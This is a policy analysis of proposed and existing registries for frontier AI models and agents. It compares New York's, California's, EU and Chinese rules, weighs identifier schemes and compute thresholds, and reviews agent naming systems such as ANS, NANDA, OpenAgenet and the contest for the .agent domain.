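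The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer that failed to file for a whole year would owe $365,000 in daily fines, less than 0.08% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Wiley Rein counts a missing disclosure statement among the violations. Still, most of these companies will probably file, because the form requires little information and the few companies that qualify are easy to find. Each must also pay a share of the office's running costs. The office can recover that money from a company that never filed, so a company would avoid little besides paperwork by not filing.

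New York's law doesn't require a developer with revenue of $400 million to register, however capable its model, though the developer must still publish transparency reports and report incidents. Companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models are also exempt. A Manhattan bank that runs its customer service on a frontier model files nothing and has no duty to check whether the model's developer has filed. Section 1428 doesn't give the office power to remove a company from the list. New York has therefore created a compulsory list without the duty on buyers that Hadfield relies on for her off-switch.

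The duty to file applies to developing and operating a frontier model as well as deploying one, so the law covers models that never leave the company. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the office, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### California's reports without a register

New York took most of its definitions from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. California exempts the reports and summaries from its public records law.

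California doesn't require developers to register. The state learns about a developer when it submits something, so if a company has sent nothing, officials can't tell from their files whether it has had no incidents, has failed to report one or isn't covered by the law. New York's disclosure statement reduces that uncertainty for large developers by identifying them before anything goes wrong. DWT notes that California gave the agency in charge no broad power to make rules, so the legislature would most likely have to act to create a register later.

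### The European Union's list of models

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a register of frontier models. The European Commission's *Article 52*, as amended to July 2026, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks serious enough to affect the whole EU market. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the Act's test, usually measured by training computation, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. A notification may therefore arrive before the model is finished.

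The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model is treated as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, or after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

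A developer that doesn't notify the Commission may still have its model listed under these powers, with all the duties that follow. Domain registries have no similar power, since nobody becomes a registrant without applying. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, several hundred times the total of New York's daily fines over a year.

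Under Article 52(6), the Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The article sets no deadline for the first edition, so the list may not have been published yet. It also doesn't specify what an entry should contain. A customer could learn from a bare list of names that a model falls under the stricter rules, but not whether its developer follows them.

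The Act's other register is a database of "high-risk" systems, which the law identifies by their use in eight fields such as education, law enforcement and migration. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model must register the tool, but the model's developer does not have to register anything. A public authority that uses the tool must register its use too. This makes the database the closest thing in Western law to a register of deployments, although McKernon and colleagues describe it as mainly a contact directory.

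The database will probably contain few entries for some time. Regulation 2026/1744, a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for systems in the database's eight fields from August 2026 to December 2027. Even then, most private uses of a frontier model will remain outside the database because they don't fall into any of those fields.

### China's filing before launch

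China's registers are older. According to McKernon and colleagues, rules from 2021 created a national register of algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers have ten days from making a service available to report their name, the algorithm's field of use and a self-assessment. Further rules that took effect in August 2023 require providers of generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, providers do both before launch.

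The government reviews a model's answers as well as the paperwork. Hadfield describes a 2024 draft security standard that required a model to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard question bank "correctly". The procedure is called filing, but a regulator that can delay a launch until it is satisfied with the answers is running a licensing system by Guha and colleagues' definition.

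The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, publishes the names of the services that have filed. The list grew from 302 services at the end of 2024 to 346 at the end of March 2025. An app built on a listed model can use a simpler local procedure, and must display the model's name and filing number. This requirement links a deployment to a listed model, which neither New York's register nor the EU's list of models does. If a provider launches without filing, officials can order it to suspend the service, and they can have foreign services blocked.

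China's register partly addresses Guha and colleagues' worry about volume, since a regulator has handled hundreds of services and made filing a practical condition of launch. It offers less evidence about whether a register can keep frontier AI safe. McKernon and colleagues conclude that China designed it mainly to manage AI's effect on public opinion and to prevent social disruption. The filing rules also exclude models never offered to the public, so a developer could train and use a very capable model internally without appearing on the register. The register also depends on the state's existing control over websites, which an international registry would not have.

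### Whether the American laws will last

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard. DWT thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets. The administration has since called for federal law to override (pre-empt) state AI laws, including those on AI development.

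An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The federal government has to persuade a court that the law is invalid, or Congress has to pass a statute overriding it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and has contested every federal attempt to do so since that December (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

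In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill in Congress that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The pre-emption would cover laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Section 1428 applies to developing, deploying and operating a frontier model, so a statute like this might override the duty for development and leave the courts to decide whether it also does so for deployment and operation. New York could then lose its authority over a model during training, before anyone outside the company can use it.

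Congress has not pre-empted state AI laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in the November midterms, though she thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. The patchwork is still growing. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists an Illinois law, SB 315, that starts in 2027.

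In the meantime, states could share confidential safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use, as Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. New York is well placed to try this because its AI office is part of the state's financial regulator. Officials in other states could then read reports that their own laws don't entitle them to demand, but they would still see only what at least one state's law requires developers to submit.

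## What an identifier for an AI system would have to name

New York's register will list companies, the European Union's will list models, and China's already lists services. They differ in what an entry refers to, a question that seldom arises for internet registries. The second premise, identity, requires an answer that holds for as long as the entry exists.

### Names and addresses identify places

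Domain names make good identifiers. The registry's database can't hold the same .org name twice, and only the registry can create a valid one. The charity that bought a .org name keeps it for as long as it renews it, even if it moves to another hosting company, rewrites its website and replaces all its computers. It can also sell the name, and then only the buyer holds it. The name carries no information about what the charity publishes there. An address block has the same properties. For example, a provider can replace every machine that uses the block without telling its registry.

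These properties are easy to achieve because a name or an address identifies a place in a system, much as a street address identifies a plot of land regardless of what stands on it. An AI registry would have to identify the model itself, because a regulator wants to know what the model can do, and a customer wants to know whether the model behind a website is the one that passed a safety test. An entry that stayed the same while the model changed would mislead both.

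A register of things can work, as it does for cars, whose identification numbers stay with them through repairs and changes of owner. But a car is in one place at a time and nobody can duplicate it, whereas anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can copy them perfectly, alter the copy or merge it with another model. A developer that sells its weights can also keep them.

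### What an entry could refer to

There are at least six candidates, from the most lasting to the most fleeting:

- the developer, the company or person that trained the model
- the model family, a named line such as GPT-4 that covers several versions
- the exact weights
- the service, the website or programming interface through which customers reach one or more models
- the agent, including its tools and memory
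- the running instance, such as a single chat session

The developer is the easiest to identify, because it already has a name and a number under company law. But an entry that named only the developer would not show which of its models someone was dealing with. Naming the model family would narrow this down, but the developer decides which models belong to the family and may change a model without changing the name.

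The exact weights are the only candidate that a computer can compare as strictly as it compares two domain names. It does this with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that give the same string. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces 64 characters, which begin 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Changing one parameter out of a trillion would alter a model's hash just as thoroughly, though users probably wouldn't notice a difference in its answers.

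A hash needs no issuing authority, because anyone with the file can compute it. A developer could submit the hash to a registry, and an inspector could later check that the file on the developer's servers still matched it. A customer who reaches the model over the internet never sees the file and would have to trust the operator. The hash also covers only the file, so it stays the same if the operator rewrites the model's standing instructions, gives it access to a bank account or lets it work on each question for an hour instead of a second.

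Customers see a service, but its operator can replace the model behind it overnight. The same is true of an agent. *AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) proposes permanent identifiers for AI systems that write research papers, each tied to a human operator with a verified researcher identifier. The record names the underlying model and its version, but the operator decides whether to keep the identifier when the model changes. One operator might request a new identifier with every frontier release, while another might keep the old one for years.

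Such an identifier, like a domain name, can stay the same when the model behind it changes. That suits a journal editor who needs to find the person responsible for fabricated data. It would be less useful to a regulator who wants to know when a more capable model is deployed.

### IDs for running instances

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose identifying instances, the shortest-lived of the candidates. They treat an instance as roughly one user and one history of interaction. They want to tell instances apart because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. Their proposal is modeled on an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the maintenance and incident records of a particular Boeing 747.

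The identifier has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. It also contains or links to other information, and Chan and colleagues suggest starting with the system card (the developer's description of the system and its tests), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that this one created. A session that a user saves and reopens would keep its ID. If the user regenerated an answer and continued both versions of the conversation, each branch would get its own ID with a link to the original. A fine-tuned system would get a new system identifier, also with a link to the original.

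One of their examples is an agent that starts sub-agents with several providers and has each make fraudulent phone calls. If the telephone company had recorded the sub-agents' IDs, investigators could follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The user could prevent this by choosing providers that issue no IDs, or by running the model at home. The telephone company could then refuse to connect agents without an ID.

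An ID is of little use unless it belongs to the system that presents it. Encryption protects against an attacker altering an ID in transit, and digital signatures protect against forgery. An attacker could also attach somebody else's genuine ID to a different agent. To address this, Chan and colleagues point to standards that bind a record of origin to a piece of content, which could tie an ID to an instance's output. They note that ORCID and DOI, the identifiers commonly used for researchers and documents, offer no reliable check of this sort.

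This design has no central registry. The company that runs a system issues its IDs, and Chan and colleagues leave to future work the details of how this would apply to people who run models themselves. Accuracy is a problem even for large companies. Chan and colleagues observe that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but had not updated the system card from the original release. They recommend only limited experiments, mainly where AI systems move money or contact people.

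*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by members of the same group, separates the ID from two kinds of information it might carry. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. Certification makes claims about the agent that others can check, such as which tools it can use or how it handles private data. An agent ID could include both, but it still refers to a single instance.

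The 2025 paper also explains why existing identifiers aren't enough. An IP address may change, and several users may share one. An access token identifies an agent's account to the service that issued it, but doesn't link the agent's activity there to its activity elsewhere. The paper leaves open whether certain agent IDs need a registry.

### Six hard cases

The table shows when a new entry would be needed in six awkward cases. It omits running instances because every case creates new ones, and each would need its own entry in a registry of instances.

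| Case | Developer | Family | Exact weights | Service | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned open-weight model | If whoever tuned it counts as a developer | No | Yes | If offered to others | Operator's choice |
| Compressed copy | No | No | Yes | If a new host offers it | Operator's choice |
| Smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs | If someone new trained it | Unclear | Yes | If offered to others | Operator's choice |
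| Service that routes between models | No | No | No, if each model has one | Yes, one | Operator's choice |
| Team of agents under one account | No | No | No | No | One for the team, or one each |
| Model used only inside its developer | No, if already listed | If it starts a new family | Yes | No | Operator's choice |

An outsider can modify a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding, the outsider becomes the provider of a new model, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For an original that took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that, so a registry that used this threshold would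 usually not need a separate entry for a version without them.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the one-third test applies only to parties other than the original developer, and that anything the original developer does after the main training run counts as work on the same model. A large change can therefore create a new model if someone else makes it, but not if the original developer does.

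Quantisation, a common way to compress a model, stores each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 100 billion parameters takes 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 50 gigabytes at four. The smaller copy often behaves much like the original, but its hash is different and doesn't show where the copy came from. A register of weights would have to rely on somebody to declare the connection. Registering the family avoids this problem.

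Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, its parent. The student has its own weights and may share none with the parent, even if it has learned much of what the parent can do. The European Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The Commission also lets developers leave out the parent's training when counting the student's computation. Suppose training the parent took 5 × 10^25 operations, generating unpublished answers for the student to learn from took 10^24, and training the student on them took 2 × 10^24. The student's total is 3 × 10^24, less than a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the parent's developer also made the student, the Commission's broad idea of a "model" might put both under one entry. If another developer made it, the student would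 probably have its own entry and fall below the threshold.

A chatbot service may send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. Under the 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues, the system identifier should change whenever the underlying model does, so one conversation could go through several identifiers in a few minutes. Registering the service once and listing the models behind it would be simpler, but an investigator would then need the operator's logs to find out which model gave a particular answer.

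When a customer runs a team of agents, the account identifies the customer but doesn't show how many agents are running. If a lead agent starts 50 helpers and each helper starts four more, the account covers 251 instances, some of which may last only seconds. A central registry could hardly keep up with them, but records of which agent started which would let the operator reconstruct what happened. A register of models also doesn't show what the team can do together. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* against assuming that hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computation to train.

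A model that only its developer uses may never be registered. McKernon and colleagues would require registration before public deployment, which leaves such models out. The European Commission closes part of this gap by treating internal use as placing a model on the market if the model does work essential to a product or service for others, or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens a company's job applicants in Paris would probably qualify, but one that only helps to design its successor probably wouldn't, because the AI Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. New York avoids the gap by registering developers, but developers needn't disclose their internal models in their entries.

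### Thresholds set by training computation

A registry also has to decide which models are large enough to need an entry. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, each a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. California and New York set their lines at 10^26. For many large language models, the European Commission gives a simple approximation:

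C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and four to calculate how the parameters should change. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. Doubling the parameters would raise this to 1.8 × 10^25, above the threshold.

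This measure is attractive because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but the estimate is rough. The Commission accepts an error of 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25.

People also disagree about which computation to count. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the computation behind all 100 if the answers are private, but none of it if they are publicly available. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count work twice when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, and what should happen if models learn continuously after release. Counting all the computation used to run such models could put a great many of them over the threshold, including some that are not especially capable.

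As computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more developers. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second, but runs at half that speed in practice, needs about 5.6 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, a developer would pay about $11 million to reach the European threshold and $111 million to reach the American one. If the price of computation halved, so would both figures, and a threshold meant for frontier developers would also cover companies well behind them.

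In July 2025, France and Germany wanted the Commission to raise the threshold for "systemic" AI models, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026. By April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, though tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

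The threshold largely determines the size of the register. The EU uses a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, as a guide to which models count as general-purpose. The research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Many of those models would have little to do with frontier risk.

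Computation spent at run time creates the opposite problem, because it can make a model more capable without adding to its training total. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained to reason at length before it answers, and models of this kind do better on many tasks when given more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. The Commission could still list such a model on its own initiative, but only if officials noticed how capable it was.

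### Registering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argue that American law on frontier AI should apply to companies rather than models, for example to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Few companies spend that much, and their spending changes more slowly than their models do. Much less would then depend on where one model ends and another begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss regulation in general, but their argument bears directly on what a register should list.

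A company covered by the law might have to report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its systems. Between reports, it might also have to disclose any decision likely to greatly increase capability or risk. Nobody would need to settle whether the decision produced a new model, an update or a new product. The reporting could also cover systems used only inside the company, and dangers that a registry entry for a model would not cover, such as the theft of a valuable training method or sabotage by an employee.

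They compare AI with banks and medicines. American regulators approve medicines one by one, and a medicine doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory because of something its maker does. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so much of banking law applies to the institution. AI seems closer to banking, at least while the developer runs the model and can change it at any time. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the comparison with medicines fits better.

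One objection is that a company could divide its research among subsidiaries so that none of them spent $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. This is convincing for well-known American companies, but less so for a foreign developer whose accounts American officials can't inspect.

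Ball and Ramakrishnan take another objection more seriously. If dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models well behind the frontier, a spending test will miss many of the people who build and run them. They admit they have no very good answer for those systems, but maintain that frontier companies would still present distinctive risks and need their own rules.

A list of companies would also be of limited use to relying parties. A hospital checking whether a particular model had been suspended would find only the developer's name. If the regulator struck a developer off the list, it would affect all the developer's models, including those nobody had complained about. Hadfield's off-switch suspends a single model, so it needs an entry for that model.

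A register could therefore list models under companies, as one registrant can hold many domain names. Each developer would declare its model families and the services that use them, and submit hashes that inspectors could use to check particular files. It would also have to report significant changes, unlike a domain name holder, who can change a website without reporting it. The register would cover compressed copies, routing services and internal models reasonably well, provided that a listed company was responsible for them. It would not reveal people outside those companies who ran modified open-weight models on their own.

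## Naming and directory systems being built for AI agents

Several groups are building registries for AI agents, and most of them borrow from the DNS. They list agents rather than frontier models, so they cover only part of what a registry of frontier AI deployments would need, but they are the closest thing so far to a test of whether internet registries are a useful model for one. Domain name companies are doing much of the work, and CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* notes that they have a commercial interest in the result because they would like to sell the names.

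### How the Agent Name Service works

The Agent Name Service (ANS) started as a design for a directory in which one agent could find another and check who provides it. In *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) proposed names that list the agent, what it does, its provider and its version, as in textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1. They recommended that a governing authority "similar to ICANN" register the first three parts of each name.

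An agent goes through five steps in this design:

1. Registration. The operator sends a registration authority a description of the agent and a request for a certificate. The authority checks the operator's identity and the description, obtains the certificate from a certificate authority and enters the agent in the registry.
2. Lookup. Another agent sends the name to the ANS service, which searches the registry for a matching entry.
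3. Verification. The service checks the listed agent's signature and certificate, including whether the certificate is still in force. It returns the agent's network address only if everything is in order.
4. Renewal. The operator applies again before the certificate expires, and the registration authority repeats its checks.
5. Removal. The registry deletes or flags the entry, and the certificate authority revokes the certificate, for example after someone steals the agent's key. Anyone who checks the certificate will then reject it.

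A year later, *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) tied the system to the DNS. An agent's name now consists of a version number followed by an ordinary domain name. This removes the need for a new ICANN, because the DNS already guarantees that no two operators hold the same domain. The registration authority confirms that the operator controls the domain and issues two certificates, one like those websites use and one for the agent's identity. The system also relies on a transparency log, a public record that nobody can alter without being detected.

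This version is a running service. GoDaddy (2025), a large domain registrar, opened its ANS interface to outside developers in November 2025. According to GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation*, the operator submits a request, proves control of the domain, and then receives both certificates. The proof is automatic if the operator bought the name from GoDaddy; otherwise the operator adds a code to the domain's DNS records. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* is a public directory of agents that have completed this process.

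Using domain names made ANS easier to run but weakened its original identity check. The 2025 design required the registration authority to confirm the legal entity behind an agent. Control of a domain shows only that the operator can change the domain's settings, so an agent could pass the check even if its operator bought the domain under a false name.

The certificates also reveal little about how the agent works. *ANS v2* (2026), the draft specification, describes how an operator can change an agent's code after an audit without invalidating the certificate or taking the agent offline. The version number in the agent's name reflects these changes only if the operator registers a new version after each one.

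### The NANDA Index and OpenAgenet

The NANDA Index, a design led by MIT researchers, was motivated by the same weakness. A website's certificate proves control of a domain but "says nothing about an agent's code or behaviour", as Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond DNS*. They also think the DNS is too slow for agents that appear, move and disappear within seconds.

The proposed central index stores at most 120 bytes per agent, so a trillion entries would fit in 120 terabytes. Each entry points to a longer document, called AgentFacts, which the operator can store elsewhere and update without changing the index. AgentFacts lists the agent's capabilities and current network addresses. Companies, consortiums or certification bodies sign the claims in it, and another agent checks their signatures before connecting. The two agents then communicate directly, much as a laptop connects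 to a website once the DNS has given it the site's IP address.

An issuer removes an agent by revoking the agent's signed credentials. Raskar and colleagues want revocation to take effect in under a second, and propose credentials that expire within five minutes. An agent that checks only whether a credential has expired could therefore trust a revoked one for up to five minutes. Even that delay is far shorter than the time a deletion from the DNS root takes.

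NANDA isn't meant to contain every agent. Raskar and colleagues call it a "quilt" of registries, in which a company can list its agents individually or give only a pointer to its own agent store. They concede that the index will hold poorer information about agents whose owners control them tightly. It may omit the agents a company most wants to keep private.

OpenAgenet comes closer to copying ICANN, with a Root platform, registrars and separate discovery services (Xu, 2026, *OpenAgenet*). Xu works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. To register an agent, its provider creates a cryptographic key and sends a registrar a signed description of the agent. The registrar checks that the provider controls the agent's identifier and passes the entry to the Root platform. The Root platform checks the entry again, verifies the registrar's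 authority and signs a proof of publication. Discovery services then copy the entry into their search indexes, and anyone who wants to use the agent can verify the proof first.

The Root platform authorises registrars by giving them credentials, so it can suspend, revoke or restore a registrar's credential as well as an agent's listing. Other services, called governance indexers, track the state of these authorisations, so a user could check whether the registrar that vouched for an agent was still in good standing. The system only works if discovery services refresh their copies of these records, because a search index that missed an update could keep offering a suspended agent.

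| System | What it checks | How an agent loses its listing | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | Control of a domain name | Its certificate is revoked and its entry removed or flagged | Running service; specifications still in draft |
| NANDA Index | Claims signed by companies or certification bodies | Its credentials expire or the issuer withdraws them | Paper with prototype software |
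| OpenAgenet | Control of a cryptographic key, and the registrar's authority | Its registration is suspended or revoked | Reference software and a deployment |

Xu cautions that access to one working deployment of OpenAgenet doesn't prove that independently built versions will work together, and that coordination between several Root platforms still needs development. Until that coordination exists, whoever runs the Root platform has a position much like ICANN's, but without the decades of habit that lead operators to follow ICANN's root.

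### Standards and adoption

None of these systems is an internet standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes most of the internet's technical standards, held a special session on agent discovery in Vienna in July 2026. According to Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, participants had been discussing a charter since August, but the IETF had not formed a working group by September. The ANS draft is an independent, informational submission, so it would not become a standard even if the IETF's editors published it.

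Several other proposals compete with ANS. Verisign has proposed two new types of DNS record, one describing how to connect to an agent and the other listing where to find such descriptions. Identity Digital, another registry operator, wants to give agents a lasting identity that investigators could trace even after a domain changed hands. Groundmark, led by the former head of the registrar Tucows, would work without a central registry. Its agents sign each request, and an identity service that must disclose its methods vouches for the operator.

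ANS has the most visible commercial backing. *Register Agents with GoDaddy ANS*, from the business software company MuleSoft, explains how the company's customers can register agents from within its products. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, took in ANS on 10 November, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026). But it is unclear how many agents have registered or, more importantly, how many companies refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Agent Name Service's own website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still describes the specifications as "drafts under active development".

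Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, is more confident, arguing in *AI agents still have a trust problem* that the internet already has the blueprint for a solution. GoDaddy helped to develop ANS and sells the domain names it requires. The blueprint does exist, but two agents can already exchange messages without ANS, so it lacks the incentive for adoption that made the DNS hard to avoid.

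### The contest for .agent

A top-level domain for agents could set stricter conditions than ANS, because its operator would decide who could register. ICANN accepted applications for new top-level domains between 30 April and 12 August 2026, its first round since 2012. The fee was $227,000 per application (Murphy, 2026, *New gTLDs*).

On 7 October ICANN revealed 1,615 applications for new top-level domains from 481 applicants. Thirteen were for .agent, more than for .agi and .asi combined, according to CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs*. That made .agent the most contested name, as .app was in 2012, according to CircleID's *From Apps to Agents*. OpenAI and Meta applied for .agent, as did Google's registry company and the domain businesses Radix and XYZ.COM, according to CircleID's *The TLD Fight Is On*. OpenAI also applied for .agi, .asi and .model, while Anthropic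 applied only for .anthropic and .claude.

In 2012, rival applicants settled 218 of 234 such contests with private auctions in which the losers shared the winner's payment, according to *CPE, auctions, and the 2026 gTLD round*, a guide by Agent Community, one of the bidders for .agent. ICANN has now banned these deals. It will settle a contest by its own auction or by "community priority evaluation", in which a community's application can defeat all the commercial ones (ICANN, 2026).

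The Agent Community is attempting the second route. It calls itself a community of people who build and operate agents. Its founder, Nemethi (2026), reports nearly 30,000 members in *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took*. Membership is free, so the number is weak evidence of commitment, but organisations such as Hugging Face, Brave and Replit have signed letters of support. A company filed the .agent application, and an independent non-profit, the Agent Community Foundation, would direct the registry's policy.

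Under the proposed rules, every .agent name would belong to an identified person or organisation that accepts responsibility for the agents using it. Anyone could check from the name that somebody had accepted responsibility, though the holder's identity could stay private until there was a need to reveal it. Nemethi offered these rules as terms of the registry's contract with ICANN. If ICANN approves them, a later owner of the registry could not simply drop them.

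The application needs 12 of 16 points from an independent panel to win outright. It can earn up to six for showing that the community exists, four for the fit between the community and the name, two for its registration rules and four for endorsements. The name could lose points because "agent" can also mean an estate agent, a travel agent or a spy. A name that strongly matches the community but has other common meanings earns two points, so the application would then need ten of the remaining twelve. If the panel found no real match, the application would need full marks on everything else. The threshold was 14 in 2012, when only five community applications succeeded.

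The new rules may also help the applicant. Kathy Kleiman, a co-founder of ICANN's group for non-commercial users, objects that they measure support within the community as the applicant defines it, rather than among everyone who shares the name. If she is right, estate agents would have little influence unless they organised formal opposition.

If no community application reaches 12 points, the name goes to auction. ICANN's auction for .app in 2015 raised $25 million, and the foundation could not afford to bid that much.

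Some of the thirteen applicants from October may have dropped out, because they could withdraw or switch to a backup name. On 17 November ICANN confirmed that 1,610 applications would proceed and opened a period for comments and objections that lasts until March 2027, according to CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation*. ICANN's public database, *Applications*, will list the remaining contests only after a review of the names themselves. Nemethi expects the community evaluation in 2027. The .agent domain doesn't exist yet, so nobody can register a name in it.

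### Esther Dyson's case for a strict registry

Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair, has made the fullest argument for using .agent to regulate. She is a named adviser to the Agent Community Foundation, and discloses this at the start of her essay, adding that she isn't involved for money. Dyson (2026), in *Know your .agent!*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Punishment can't deter an AI agent, which people can copy, alter or switch off without making it suffer. Responsibility has to fall on a person or organisation.
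2. The companies that profit from agents should not set the rules for them.
3. ICANN is a weak regulator. It leaves most decisions about registrants' identity and conduct to each registry, and anyone who pays can have a .org name.
4. An individual registry can still be strict. Only educational institutions can use .edu, and only government bodies can use .gov.
5. A community-run .agent registry could therefore make operators prove their identity, meet transparency rules and carry liability insurance.

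The .edu and .gov domains support Dyson's main point that strict registries can exist inside a permissive system. Their registries have an easier job, though, because they can rely on other institutions to decide which colleges deserve accreditation and which offices belong to a government. No institution yet does the same for AI agents, so a .agent registry would have to develop its own checks or find someone else to do them.

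Insurance would address a gap in the identity check. A fraudster could register a company with no assets, prove its identity honestly and leave victims unable to recover their losses. An insurer would have to pay those victims, so it would have reason to investigate the company before covering it. Dyson would trust the insurer's judgement over a marketing firm's. She admits that insurance would make names more expensive but calls this "good friction". The requirement is her own proposal, and Nemethi's summary of the promised contract terms doesn't mention it.

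ICANN's weakness is a bigger problem for the plan than Dyson allows. The registry could police its registrants, but if it stopped, ICANN's compliance staff would have to enforce the contract. The strict registry would then depend on an organisation that Dyson calls "pretty laissez-faire". Clear contract terms make enforcement easier, and Nemethi says he wrote each commitment so that a reviewer could test it, but ICANN would still have to do the testing.

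If one of the big AI companies wins .agent instead, it may set much looser rules. Dyson quotes Nemethi's warning that the winner could control how people find agents, which ones look trustworthy and what a name costs. The warning probably overstates the power of a single domain ending. Operators who disliked the terms could use .com or .ai, as they also could if the Agent Community won and demanded insurance.

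### An agent without a .agent name

Suppose a fraudster runs an agent that contacts pensioners through a messaging app and asks for their bank details. The agent starts every conversation, so its victims never need to look it up. It needs an internet connection and an account with the app, but no domain name, so the .agent registry would have no contract with the fraudster, no policy to check and no entry to delete, even under Dyson's strictest rules.

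The registry would affect the fraudster only if the messaging app refused agents without a .agent name, which would also shut out every honest agent without one. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that organisations should admit only registered agents, and they look to governments to run the registry. That could make registration worthwhile, but the pressure to register would come from the organisations and the law, and a .agent name would be just one way to show compliance.

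The Agent Community accepts much of this. Its *One piece of the trusted-agent puzzle* proposes that holders of any domain could meet the same verification standard, so a bank could accept a verified agent at a .com address. This would help honest operators who already have a domain name. Dyson, too, presents .agent as a system for "honorable, public-facing AI agents" and doesn't claim it would catch the others.

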